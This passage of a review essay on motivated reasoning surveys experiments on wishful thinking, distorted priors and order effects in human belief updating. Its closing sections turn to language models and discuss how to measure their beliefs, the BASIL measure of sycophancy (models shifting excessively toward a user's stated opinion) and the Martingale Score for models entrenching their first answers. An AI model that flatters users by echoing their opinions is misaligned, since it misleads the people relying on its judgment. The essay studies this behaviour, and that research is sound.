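After this adjustment, the 444 participants who saw matching signals about themselves rated the second signal about 4 points more likely to be new if the pair was flattering (p = 0.036). In a control condition, another 454 people saw matching signals about a ball drawn from a set of 20. Bolte and Fan chose the mix of balls so that each person's prior about the ball matched her stated prior about her own test score. Here the difference was slightly negative and could have been due to chance.

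Misreported priors are less of a concern here than in Thaler's design. To produce a 4-point gap by Bayes' rule, someone who reported a prior of 50 per cent would need a true prior of about 65 per cent. However, the difference between the two conditions only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and there was no effect when participants only had to say whether the second signal was new or a copy.

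### From empty messages to informative ones

In Thaler's model, people distort informative messages to the same degree as uninformative ones, because the motive adds the same amount to the log odds however strong the evidence is. If a wish has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, a person treats favourable evidence with a ratio of 3 as if it were 3.75, and equally strong unfavourable evidence as if it were 2.4. Strong evidence outweighs a wish of this size, and Thaler concludes that precise signals would make motivated reasoners less polarized.

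Experiments with informative signals have not found distortion on this scale. In Bolte and Fan's experiment, the two matching signals have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.5. If wishful thinking had multiplied participants' odds of a preferred score by 1.25, the weights on good and bad news would have differed by about 0.49. The estimated weights were 0.64 and 0.62. In Coutts's experiment, where each signal had a ratio of 2, the same distortion would have produced a difference of 0.64, but the difference consistent with his data is at most about 0.20. These two experiments concerned pride and money, not politics, but in Thaler's experiments the gap was about as large for performance as for party.

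Kunda's account offers one explanation. If people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, they have the most freedom when a message is uninformative and less when it is informative. The task may also matter, because deciding that a source is probably lying is a smaller commitment than changing an estimate of one's own intelligence. Small misreports may also have inflated Thaler's gap.

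Conversely, Thaler's test misses a bias that only changes how strongly someone weighs evidence. Suppose someone multiplies the strength of good news by 1.3 and the strength of bad news by 0.7. She would show a large bias in an experiment with informative signals but none in Thaler's, because an uninformative message has no strength to multiply.

Surveys with realistic news cannot easily fill this gap. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) quizzed people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom about news on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. Participants then saw a fallible but informative report on each item and could change their answers. When a report contradicted an answer, people were less likely to give it up if it fitted their views. Cefala and colleagues interpret this as motivated updating, but anyone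 who was surer of those answers to begin with would also have good reason to keep them.

### Motives that have already shaped the guess

Thaler's design cannot detect a distorted prior, for the same reason that it removes the effect of honest differences in belief. Suppose a Republican's evidence about the murder rate supports a median of 53, but her wish has already moved it to 56. The message tells her whether the answer is above or below 56, and she considers the two equally likely. She will trust both messages equally unless the wish affects her again when the message arrives. A person in Little's model, whose wish has the same strength throughout, would therefore look Bayesian in this test. If Thaler's gap comes from a motive, it is evidence of distorted updating.

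Another of Thaler's results bears indirectly on distorted priors. Fake News messages always point people further in the direction of their mistake. If someone guesses 60 and the answer is 53, the message says that the answer is greater than 60. On political questions, subjects thought Fake News messages were 6.0 points more likely to be true than True News messages, or 3.4 points after Thaler accounted for which party the message favoured. They did not do this on neutral questions. Thaler argues that a motive explains both the mistaken guesses and the greater trust in Fake News, because people who want the murder rate to be high are more likely to guess too high and to believe that it is higher still.

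Thaler also found that differences in which party's messages people trusted accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in their political guesses, while age, income, education and other non-political characteristics together accounted for 7 per cent. Both results fit the idea that wishes had influenced the guesses before the experiment began. But they are correlations, and they would also appear if people adjusted extreme political beliefs toward the average. They also cannot show how far a wish moved any one person's guess, because nobody knows what that person's earlier evidence supported.

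## Assigning the motive at random and choosing when it is revealed

An experimenter can't reconstruct all the evidence behind one Republican's guess about the murder rate, but can give two groups opposite wishes at random and compare their beliefs. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a subject earns £10 if a claim is true or £10 if it is false. Random assignment balances the two groups' priors and likelihood ratios, so a lasting difference in their beliefs suggests that the wish caused it, provided the assignment is not itself evidence about the claim.

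### How random assignment exposes a distorted prior

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person will profit if a claim is true or if it is false. Everyone's evidence supports even odds, but a wish doubles the odds a person gives to the outcome she hopes for. People who will profit if the claim is true therefore report a probability of 2/3, and the others report 1/3. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the claim, they report 6/7 and 3/5. An experimenter who compared these updates with Bayes' rule would find no bias, because each person updated correctly from her own starting point. But the wish had already created a gap of 33 percentage points between the groups before the evidence arrived.

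The comparison shows an average difference between the groups but can't identify which individuals have distorted beliefs. It also needs a third group with nothing at stake to show whether hope raised one group's beliefs, lowered the other's, or both. If the groups are small, chance can leave them with different priors.

### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) gave 145 Oxford students a financial stake in the price of wheat and asked them to forecast it. They saw 12 charts of past prices and, for each, predicted the price on day 100, which could be from £4,000 to £16,000. Half the sessions consisted of "Farmers", who would sell wheat at that price, and half of "Bakers", who would have to buy it. In most sessions, students received £1 for each £1,000 of profit. They could also earn a bonus for an accurate forecast, with a maximum of £1 to £5 depending on the session.

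On average, Farmers forecast prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123). Pride is a poor explanation for this difference, because the price of wheat does not reflect on the person forecasting it.

Hedging is a poor explanation too, because it would have narrowed the gap. A Farmer makes little profit if the price is low, so a risk-averse Farmer would want to win the accuracy bonus in that case and should forecast a lower price than she expects. A Baker should do the reverse. Thirteen students admitted afterwards that they had sometimes shaded their forecasts, and Mayraz left them out. With them included, the gap was £390. Farmers also saw an arrow on the screen at £4,000, their cost of production, and Bakers saw one at £16,000, the price of their bread. If these figures influenced the forecasts, they probably lowered the Farmers' and raised the Bakers', which would also have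 narrowed the gap.

Mayraz's model of wishful thinking has the same form as Little's. It multiplies the probability of each price *x* by e^(ψκx), where κ is how much the person gains for each unit of price and ψ is her degree of optimism. If her undistorted belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the distorted belief is proportional to

e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × e^(ψκx)

which is another bell curve with the same width and a mean of μ + ψκσ². The shift is therefore larger when she is less certain. This fits the results, since the gap was £635 for the six charts about which students were least confident and £269 for the other six. The wish need not be strong. If a typical student's belief had a standard deviation of £2,000, a gap of £452 would require each extra £1 of profit to multiply the odds of a price by only 1.06.

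Paying more for accuracy did not reduce the gap. The gap was £298, £569 and £645 in sessions with maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5, although these differences could have been due to chance. The results are evidence against models in which people choose how far to deceive themselves by weighing the pleasure of a belief against the harm from being wrong. One such model, by Brunnermeier and Parker, predicts that the gap falls to a fifth when the bonus is five times as large, and Mayraz could reject that prediction (p = 0.014). A smaller reduction is harder to rule out, and the model would predict one if students also wanted to be right for its own sake. They may have, and a bonus five times as large would then have increased their total incentive to be accurate by much less than five times.

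The gap was larger among students who were more confident in their forecasts and among those who thought market prices were predictable. Neither difference was clearly significant, so this is only weak evidence against the possibility that students thought the task impossible and just named the price they wanted. A more serious weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions, and there were only 12 sessions. A question asked aloud could have influenced a dozen people in the same role, and his standard errors do not allow for this. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez later failed to replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead.

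### The threat of a shock or a loss

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether people deceive themselves to relieve anxiety about something bad. They suspected that earlier experiments had produced mixed results because they mostly offered people something to gain. In their first experiment, subjects saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the dangerous direction, the subject had a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within the next eight seconds. The dangerous direction was left in some blocks of trials and right in others. The subject's answer did not affect her chance of a shock, and she earned more on average if she answered correctly.

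Someone who wants to avoid a shock has a motive to believe she saw the safe tilt. Engelmann and colleagues therefore measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns. Because each tilt was dangerous in some trials and safe in others, a general tendency to see one tilt more easily could not produce the difference. In later experiments, subjects risked losing money they had received at the start instead of getting a shock.

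| Subjects | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy on dangerous patterns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches in a row | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 407 | Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |

The drop was statistically significant in every experiment. In the shock experiment, subjects also stated their confidence, under a payment rule that rewards honesty. On average, they put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6 per cent, and the pattern appeared half the time. A Bayesian's beliefs about a run of such patterns should average 50 per cent.

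Accuracy also dropped more when the pattern was harder to identify. Engelmann and colleagues attribute this to self-deception being easier when the evidence is ambiguous, but a wish of constant strength would produce the same result. When a glimpse of the pattern leaves someone near even odds, even a weak wish can change her answer. The experimenters chose tilts that people would identify correctly about 80, 70 or 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the evidence from each glance comes from one of two overlapping bell curves, and a wish multiplies the odds of the safe pattern by 1.05. Accuracy should then drop by about 2, 3 and 7 percentage points. The observed drops were 2.4, 2.5 and about 8.

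Hedging would again work against the result, because a risk-averse subject should favour answering "dangerous" so as to win the accuracy payment when she is about to lose money. Two other explanations are that subjects might have answered "safe" because they felt their answer could protect them, or that the sight of a dangerous pattern might have frightened them into answering at random. Engelmann and colleagues report evidence against both. Two of the experiments included trials with nothing at stake, which can help test the fear explanation. A wish should raise accuracy on safe patterns above its level in those trials, whereas fear should only lower accuracy on dangerous ones.

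In the first three experiments, raising the payment for accuracy (from €1 to €20, from £0.10 to £8 and from £0.05 to £10) did not significantly reduce wishful thinking. People reported concentrating harder and took longer to answer, but they were no more accurate. In the dot task, where people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, higher payments reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. This suggests that higher payments reduce wishful thinking when they lead people to collect better evidence, because a wish then has less influence on their answers. But people chose how hard to work, so those who responded to the payment may have differed from the rest in other ways.

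People reported more anxiety about losing £5 than £0.10, but the larger threatened loss increased wishful thinking by less than 3 points, which could have been due to chance. This result is a problem for any model in which the wish grows in proportion to what is at stake, including Mayraz's.

In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain. They found wishful thinking about losses and pessimism about gains. Hedging cannot easily explain the difference, because someone who considered only her final payment would have hedged equally in both cases. The result fits Barron's urn experiment, where people who could gain £10 showed no bias, but it does not explain why Mayraz's students were optimistic about their profits.

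### Arithmetic errors that excuse a selfish choice

If different priors caused these biases, the biases should disappear when a question leaves no room for prior beliefs. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Motivated Errors*, tested whether people make more mistakes when a mistake would justify keeping money for themselves. Their three sets of experiments had 5,432 subjects. People made errors in addition when the errors helped to excuse a selfish choice, but not on the same kind of sum when the experimenters removed the selfish motive, which rules out poor arithmetic as the explanation.

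Exley and Kessler report that selfish motives also affected subtler mistakes, such as treating two related pieces of evidence as independent and giving too much weight to an irrelevant starting number. The motives made these errors more common in some cases and less common in others, so they did not always make people worse at reasoning.

It is less clear whether people believed their wrong answers. Someone may know that a sum is probably larger than she is claiming but find it convenient to act as though she had made an honest mistake, which would be motivated behaviour without a motivated belief. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister's *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)* reproduced the published results exactly by running the original code on the original data. This confirms the calculations but does not test whether new subjects would behave the same way.

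### Arguing for an assigned side

Some of the largest effects of assigned motives come from experiments in which people argue for a side. In legal bargaining experiments by Babcock, Loewenstein and others, subjects played either the plaintiff or the defendant in the same case and predicted how much a judge would award, with a financial incentive to be accurate. Plaintiffs predicted significantly higher awards than defendants did, and the disagreement caused some pairs to miss settlements that would have left both better off.

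Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied the same process at two international debating competitions, where debaters defend a randomly assigned side. The debaters' beliefs moved toward that side. Engelmann and colleagues note that paying debaters for accurate answers had no detectable effect on how much they persuaded themselves or how far apart the two sides moved. If the debaters had only been showing loyalty to their team, payment should have reduced the gap between the sides.

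Random assignment rules out the usual explanation that people argue for what they already believe. But a debater still has to find good arguments for one side. Mayraz points out that subjects in the bargaining experiments may have concentrated on the evidence for their own side while preparing, and then based their predictions on what they remembered best. This could have happened even if they had no wish for the judge to agree with them. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Zhang and Rand (2025) in which paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect on their beliefs to assigning them a position to argue.

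Subjects may also guess that the experimenter expects them to side with the position they have just defended, or may not want to contradict themselves. This is known as *experimenter demand*. Comparing two assigned sides cannot by itself separate demand from changed beliefs, because both would make people report more agreement with their own side.

### Why a Bayesian's conclusion does not depend on order

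Changing when people learn their side can separate some of these explanations. Bayes' rule only multiplies odds, so the same evidence leads to the same belief in any order, even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another.

For example, suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 1/2 and hears from a source that it is true. The source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. If she hears the report before learning which kind of source it is, she moves to 3/4, and then to 1 if the source is always right or back to 1/2 if it is no better than a coin flip. If she learns about the source first, she stays at 1/2 until she hears the report, and then moves to 1 or stays at 1/2. Her final belief is the same in either order, so trust in a source, which causes difficulty in other designs, does not create an order effect in a Bayesian who remembers everything.

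A motive can create a difference in prior beliefs. Suppose a person starts at even odds and reads two equally strong findings on opposite sides, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. A wish might distort how she weighs each finding she reads after learning what to hope for, or it might multiply her odds only once.

| Effect of the wish | Final odds if she learns what to hope for first | Final odds if she learns it last |
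|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Doubles the odds at each finding she reads afterwards | 4:1 | 1:1 |
| Doubles the odds once | 2:1 | 2:1 |

Only distorted updating, shown in the middle row, depends on order. The bottom row is equivalent to a distorted prior, so an experimenter who looked only at order would miss it. Comparing people with randomly assigned, opposite wishes would reveal it, so the two methods work best together.

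In their 1995 bargaining study, Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned subjects to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and told some of them their role before they read about the case and others only afterwards. Roles influenced judgments more when subjects knew them in advance. According to Little and Nunnari, later experiments that assigned people a financial incentive or a position to argue usually found the same, although one on consumer choices did not.

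### Party endorsements before or after the reasons

Little and Nunnari used the order test to find out whether party loyalty distorts how people read political arguments. In their first study, 1,500 Americans said how likely they would be to vote for each of six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully make it look like a Democratic or a Republican cause. For example, some people read that two prominent Democrats supported a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado and that two Republicans opposed it. Everyone also read a short reason for or against each proposition, either before or after the endorsements.

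The study reproduced several results that researchers often attribute to motivated reasoning. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to support a proposition when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. They also rated reasons that agreed with their initial opinion about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Someone who believes her party has good judgment could do both without any directional motive.

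If loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came before them. Instead, its effect was about 0.8 points smaller (standard error 0.9), so an increase of much more than 1 point is unlikely. People were also no better at remembering reasons that suited their party when they already knew which side the party was on.

This is good evidence against a strong partisan distortion. But each person read only one short reason about each proposition, and reading a favourable reason instead of an unfavourable one raised support by only 4 or 5 points. If people gave agreeable reasons one and a half times as much weight as disagreeable ones, the order effect would have been only about 1 point, so the study cannot rule out a bias of that size.

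### Arguing positions learned early or late

In the second study, Little and Nunnari removed the endorsements and had another 1,500 Americans write arguments for or against three propositions each. For each proposition, the researchers randomly assigned which side a person argued and whether the person learned this before or after reading four short pieces of information. Participants could earn a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than someone else's.

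When people learned their side late, those who argued for a proposition ended up 7.1 percentage points more likely to support it than those who argued against it. When they learned it early, the difference was nearly 12 points. Learning early therefore increased the difference by 4.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 3.8 and 6.0 points, partly because the groups started with slightly different opinions. When people were paid to predict how many others would support the proposition, the effects were about half as large but still statistically significant.

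Biased reading cannot explain the effect of learning a side late, because people had already read all the information. The effect may come from writing the argument, from experimenter demand or from a wish that affects belief directly. Demand is a weaker explanation for the extra effect of learning a side early, since both groups wrote an argument just before giving their final answers. But people who knew their side throughout also had longer to identify with it.

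The two researchers expected people who knew their side early to remember more of the information that supported it. They later asked people whether particular phrases had appeared. Knowing the side in advance improved recognition of phrases that supported it by 1.7 percentage points compared with phrases that opposed it, but the standard error was 1.3, so this could easily have been due to chance.

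Two analyses not specified in advance gave clearer results. The first used the opinions people reported after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue for a proposition became about 2 points more favourable to it, relative to those who knew they would argue against it. Little and Nunnari estimate that this accounts for about half of the order effect. In the second, people were more likely to use information in their arguments if it supported their side, and this preference was stronger when they had known their side while reading.

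Biased reading is unlikely to explain the whole order effect, because the information had little influence. Replacing four unfavourable pieces with four favourable ones raised support by only about 10 points, or roughly 1.3 points for each piece in either direction. For biased reading alone to produce a further gap of 4.7 points, people who knew their side would have had to move about 1.9 points for each agreeable piece and 0.7 for each disagreeable one. They would have been giving agreeable information nearly three times as much weight, which should probably have shown more clearly in what they remembered.

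Another possible source is the timing of the task itself. People who learned their side early moved toward it when they learned it and again when they wrote their argument. People who learned it late learned it and wrote at the same time, and they moved only about as far as the early group did when writing. The early group may have used the extra time to think of arguments, which the memory questions would not have detected.

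### Order effects without a wish

Order can affect what people remember even when they have no motive. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they understand and remember more of a text when they know what it is about. In a 1972 experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people remembered more of a vague passage about arranging things into groups if they learned beforehand that it described doing laundry.

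Little and Nunnari always put the endorsement or the assigned side at the beginning or the end, the two positions that people remember best. The laundry experiment is harder to dismiss. Someone who knows she will have to argue for ranked-choice voting reads with that purpose, so useful facts will stand out. She may finish with one-sided facts and a one-sided opinion, although she never wanted the proposal to be good. Zhang and Rand's finding that paying for attention has a similar effect makes this explanation plausible.

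Confirmation bias could also create an order effect, because someone who learns her side first may form an early leaning and then read the information in a way that confirms it. But a strong confirmation bias should have produced an order effect in the first study too. There, the endorsements changed people's opinions more than the reasons did, but they did not have a larger effect when they came first.

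The order effect for assigned sides is therefore good evidence that preparing to argue changes how people process information. It is weaker evidence that this change comes from a wish to believe their own side. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking some people to prepare the best case for a proposition and paying them if voters had rejected it, so that their task favoured one conclusion while they wished for the other.

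### Assigned wishes and lifelong ones

Experiments that assign people a new wish may understate the effect of wishes people have had all their lives. Subjects don't risk losing friends by forecasting a low price for wheat, as committed partisans might by abandoning their side's view. Partisans also choose what to read and whom to talk to, whereas these experiments gave everyone the same information.

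The endorsement study avoided part of this problem because its subjects already supported their parties, and the researchers assigned only the policy that each party appeared to favour. But the researchers had to choose propositions on which the parties had no clear position, and these may not have aroused much loyalty. On an issue that arouses stronger feelings, such as abortion, people already know where the parties stand, so an experimenter cannot wait to reveal the parties' positions. Outside the laboratory, people usually argue for sides they have chosen. Little and Nunnari suspect that party loyalty would matter more when people have chosen their side, and that politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters.

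Another approach is to change the needs that might make party loyalty attractive. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, describes an experiment in which over 2,000 Americans answered questions and received randomly assigned feedback about a week later. They heard that they had done well or badly, or that their answers were similar to or different from other people's. The feedback was meant to affect their self-esteem and sense of belonging. They then learned about political facts from signals like those Hill used. The feedback contained no political information, but it may still have affected more than motives. Someone who hears that she answered badly has a good reason to trust her own beliefs less, and so to give new evidence more weight.

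Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, suggest that motives may influence which existing knowledge people consider relevant, rather than how they judge new information in isolation. A student who has just been assigned the role of Farmer has no memories about why wheat prices should rise, while a lifelong Republican has years of memories about crime and immigration to choose from. If motives work mainly this way, participants given a new wish will have little knowledge to select from. Random assignment can show that a wish can distort a prior, but not how much of the Republican's present belief came from a wish.

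## Measuring what a language model believes before and after evidence

An experimenter cannot return a lifelong Republican to the state she was in before she first heard about crime rates. Even in a short experiment, she remembers her first answer when asked again. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, normally keeps nothing from one conversation to another. An experimenter can therefore ask it for a probability, then ask the same question in a new conversation with a piece of evidence added. The second answer cannot be an attempt to stay consistent with the first.

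It is less clear what these answers measure. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" for the probability a model gives when asked, without assuming that anything inside the model corresponds to it. The word has the same meaning here.

### Ways to obtain a prior

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely a claim is to be true, as a percentage. Another is to ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers, since models usually choose their words partly at random. The two methods can give different results, because a model that puts a claim at 70 per cent might answer "yes" every time, as a person would if she had to pick the likelier answer.

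A third method is to read the probabilities the model computes. Before producing each word or piece of a word (a *token*), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the experimenter can look up the probability of "yes". Companies do not always give access to these probabilities, which also depend on phrasing as well as belief, because the model may begin its answer with "probably" instead. The experimenter can also make the model choose repeatedly between bets and lotteries, as in the price-list method.

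The method used to measure a model's beliefs can affect how rational the model seems. Atwell and colleagues tested whether models' answers were consistent with Bayes' rule. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the typical error was 20 percentage points when they asked for a percentage once and 25 points when they asked five times. It was 42 points when they asked the model to predict how often it would give a certain answer if asked the question ten times.

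None of these methods has a clear counterpart to paying people for accuracy. A model has nothing to spend money on, and a promise of payment is just more text in the prompt. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), for example, told two models that they had 30 cents to share with someone, but the money did not exist. Developers can reward accurate probabilities during training, but that changes the model whose beliefs they wanted to measure. Payment therefore cannot separate a model's belief from an answer it has merely learned to give.

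### Separate conversations and inconsistent answers

Fresh conversations have a disadvantage too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another by looking for *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss even though each bet is fair by the bettor's own probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two things will happen, and someone gives them probabilities of 60 and 50 per cent. She should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the first happens and 50p for a similar ticket on the second. If she buys both, she pays £1.10 and gets back £1.

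Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and checked whether their answers followed three rules. The probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, a broad event cannot be less likely than a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half the scenarios. When all the questions were in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10 per cent of scenarios, and the company's smaller Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

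If an experimenter collects the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, the answers may depart from Bayes' rule only because the model didn't have its earlier answers to work from. But in a single conversation, each answer can influence the next.

Vitali and Banaji measured this influence by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the probability that each was the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated it again. It also estimated the percentage of doctors and the percentage of nurses who perform surgery, and the ratio of these percentages is the likelihood ratio. In half of the 420 conversations with each model, the question about percentages came first.

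When it came first, Claude gave a posterior of 100 per cent in all 210 conversations, compared with a median of 95 per cent when it came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other, the order effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. The GPT-4o figure is less reliable because the model at first refused to estimate the percentages when that question came first, so the researchers added an instruction to give its best guess. In a second problem, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order affected the models but not people.

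Asking for the likelihoods first made Claude's answers more consistent. It had put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which implies a 100 per cent probability that the person who performed surgery was the doctor. When asked for that probability before the likelihoods, it answered 95 per cent, which was too low by its own figures. An experimenter who used only that order might have attributed the shortfall to a reluctance to draw the conclusion, when the model had not yet produced the likelihoods.

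The same figures cast doubt on the study's main conclusion. Both models gave low ratings to a person who thought a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had used base rates in their own estimates. But if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the person the models criticized is wrong. The models' low ratings for the statement's accuracy therefore follow from what they had reported about nurses, though this does not explain why they also called the statement unfair.

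### When agreeing with the user is reasonable

*Sycophancy* in a language model is excessive agreement with the user. Researchers have often measured it by how far a model's answer moves when the user states an opinion. Atwell and colleagues object that an opinion can be evidence. Suppose a user predicts that a negotiation will succeed, and such predictions are right 60 per cent of the time whether negotiations succeed or fail. The prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a model that gave success a 50 per cent chance should raise that to 60 per cent, and only a larger increase would be sycophantic.

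To allow for this, Atwell and colleagues asked each question in three ways: with no opinion, with the opinion of someone identified only by a common first name, and with the same opinion from the user ("I believe"). They measure sycophancy as the extra shift that the user produces:

log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the other person's opinion

The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would find it acceptable. The researchers got these results by asking for a percentage once.

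| Model | Total shift toward the user's opinion | Shift toward another person's opinion | Extra shift for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The last two columns add up exactly to the total for GPT-4o mini, though not for every model. If GPT-4o mini starts at 50 per cent, another person's opinion moves it to 58 and the user's opinion moves it to 60. A study that compared only the first and last figures would measure 10 points of sycophancy, whereas this method measures 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, the corresponding figures are 50, 49 and 76, so nearly all the movement depends on who holds the opinion.

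The comparison does not show what a Bayesian would have done with the user's opinion. If GPT-4o mini treated strangers as right 58 per cent of the time and users as right 60 per cent of the time, its answers would be exactly correct by Bayes' rule. Users may know more than strangers, for instance if they took part in the conversation they are asking about. The comparison could also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues suspected that quoting one person's opinion, with nobody to disagree, might hint that the user shares it, in which case some of the shift in the middle column would be sycophancy too. They did not ask the models how often users and strangers are right, which would have given the missing likelihood ratio.

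In a small test with Llama 3.2 3B, the extra shift for the user was about one and a half times as large for "I'm pretty sure" as for "I think". Even this difference may be reasonable, since people who are sure of something may be right more often.

### The model's own Bayesian answer

BASIL's second measure compares each posterior the model reports with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Suppose the implied posterior is 57 per cent. If adding the user's opinion raises the reported posterior from 50 to 55 per cent, the error falls from 7 points to 2. If it raises the reported posterior from 65 to 70 per cent, the error grows from 8 points to 13.

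Atwell and colleagues found that, in most models, the user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The increase was inevitable because they looked only at cases in which the opinion pushed the belief further up. They also calculated the correct answer without using the opinion, so a model that sensibly treated the opinion as evidence could appear to have made a mistake.

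Even when the user gave no opinion, the typical gap between a model's posterior and its own Bayesian answer ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed that gap by at most 6 points in either direction, so most of the departure from Bayes' rule was not caused by trying to please the user.

Atwell and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers. The retrained model hardly favoured the user any more, with the extra shift for the user falling from 1.163 to 0.120. However, it now followed opinions in general, and its shift toward another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657.

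### Predicting a change of mind

A different test needs no likelihoods at all. Consider again the person who gives herself a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half on an intelligence test, and who is about to receive a signal that is right three times in four. She should expect good news 55 per cent of the time, which would raise her belief to 82 per cent, and bad news 45 per cent of the time, which would lower it to 33. The average of these is

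0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.333 = 0.60

which is where she started. This is the *martingale property*. A Bayesian expects her belief to change, but she cannot expect it to go up on average, or down, because she would then have reason to change it already.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test of whether models become more attached to their first answers as they reason. Over many questions, they fit the equation

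change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The score is β₁, which should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. For example, if the score is 0.10 and a belief of 50 per cent does not change, a belief of 80 per cent rises by 3 points in one step of reasoning and a belief of 20 per cent falls by 3.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. The models either reasoned step by step in writing (*chain of thought*) or argued against a copy of themselves. The researchers told them to think critically, told them to favour their first belief, or gave no special instructions. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to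 1. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72).

With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction, and statistically significant in 48 of these. It averaged 0.10 for contested opinions, 0.09 for papers and 0.04 for forecasts. In debates about forecasts, no score differed significantly from zero. The instructions made little difference, although models generally stuck more closely to their first forecasts when told to favour them. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in the set-ups with scores further from zero.

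### What a predictable change cannot reveal

A positive score shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the starting belief. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent to claims that are true 20 per cent of the time. It then receives signals that are right three times in four and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. For the first group, favourable signals arrive 65 per cent of the time, so the average belief rises to

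0.65 × 0.818 + 0.35 × 0.333 = 0.648

By the same reasoning, the average belief in the second group falls to 0.352. The score is 0.097/0.2, or about 0.48, even though every update was correct and the model's only fault was being too cautious at the start. The same would happen if the model began with a tentative sentence and the rating model took the caution literally. Random errors in the first rating would have the opposite effect, because a belief rated too high by chance would usually seem to fall afterwards.

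Even when the error is in how a model updates, the score does not distinguish a wish from confirmation bias. For example, two models could judge a set of claims for which the evidence is evenly balanced. The first has a wish for half of the claims to be true and the rest to be false. This wish doubles or halves its odds at the start, and again as it reasons, so its beliefs begin at 2/3 or 1/3 and end at 4/5 or 1/5. The second model has no such wish, but it happens to start at 2/3 or 1/3 and mistakenly counts its first impression as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. It ends at the same beliefs, and both models have a score of 0.8.

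The score can also miss a directional bias. If a model leans toward "yes" on every question, all its beliefs drift upward, and the intercept β₀ captures most of that drift. To detect a wish to believe, an experimenter would have to know which answer the model favoured for some reason other than its starting belief.

### How well models follow Bayes' rule without a motive

Filbry and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes more directly, using problems with a known correct answer. They invented families of proteins, told the models how each family's properties were distributed, and gave them experimental results for an unidentified protein. The models had to report the probability that the protein belonged to each family. Because the names and numbers were new, the models could not have memorized the answers and had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

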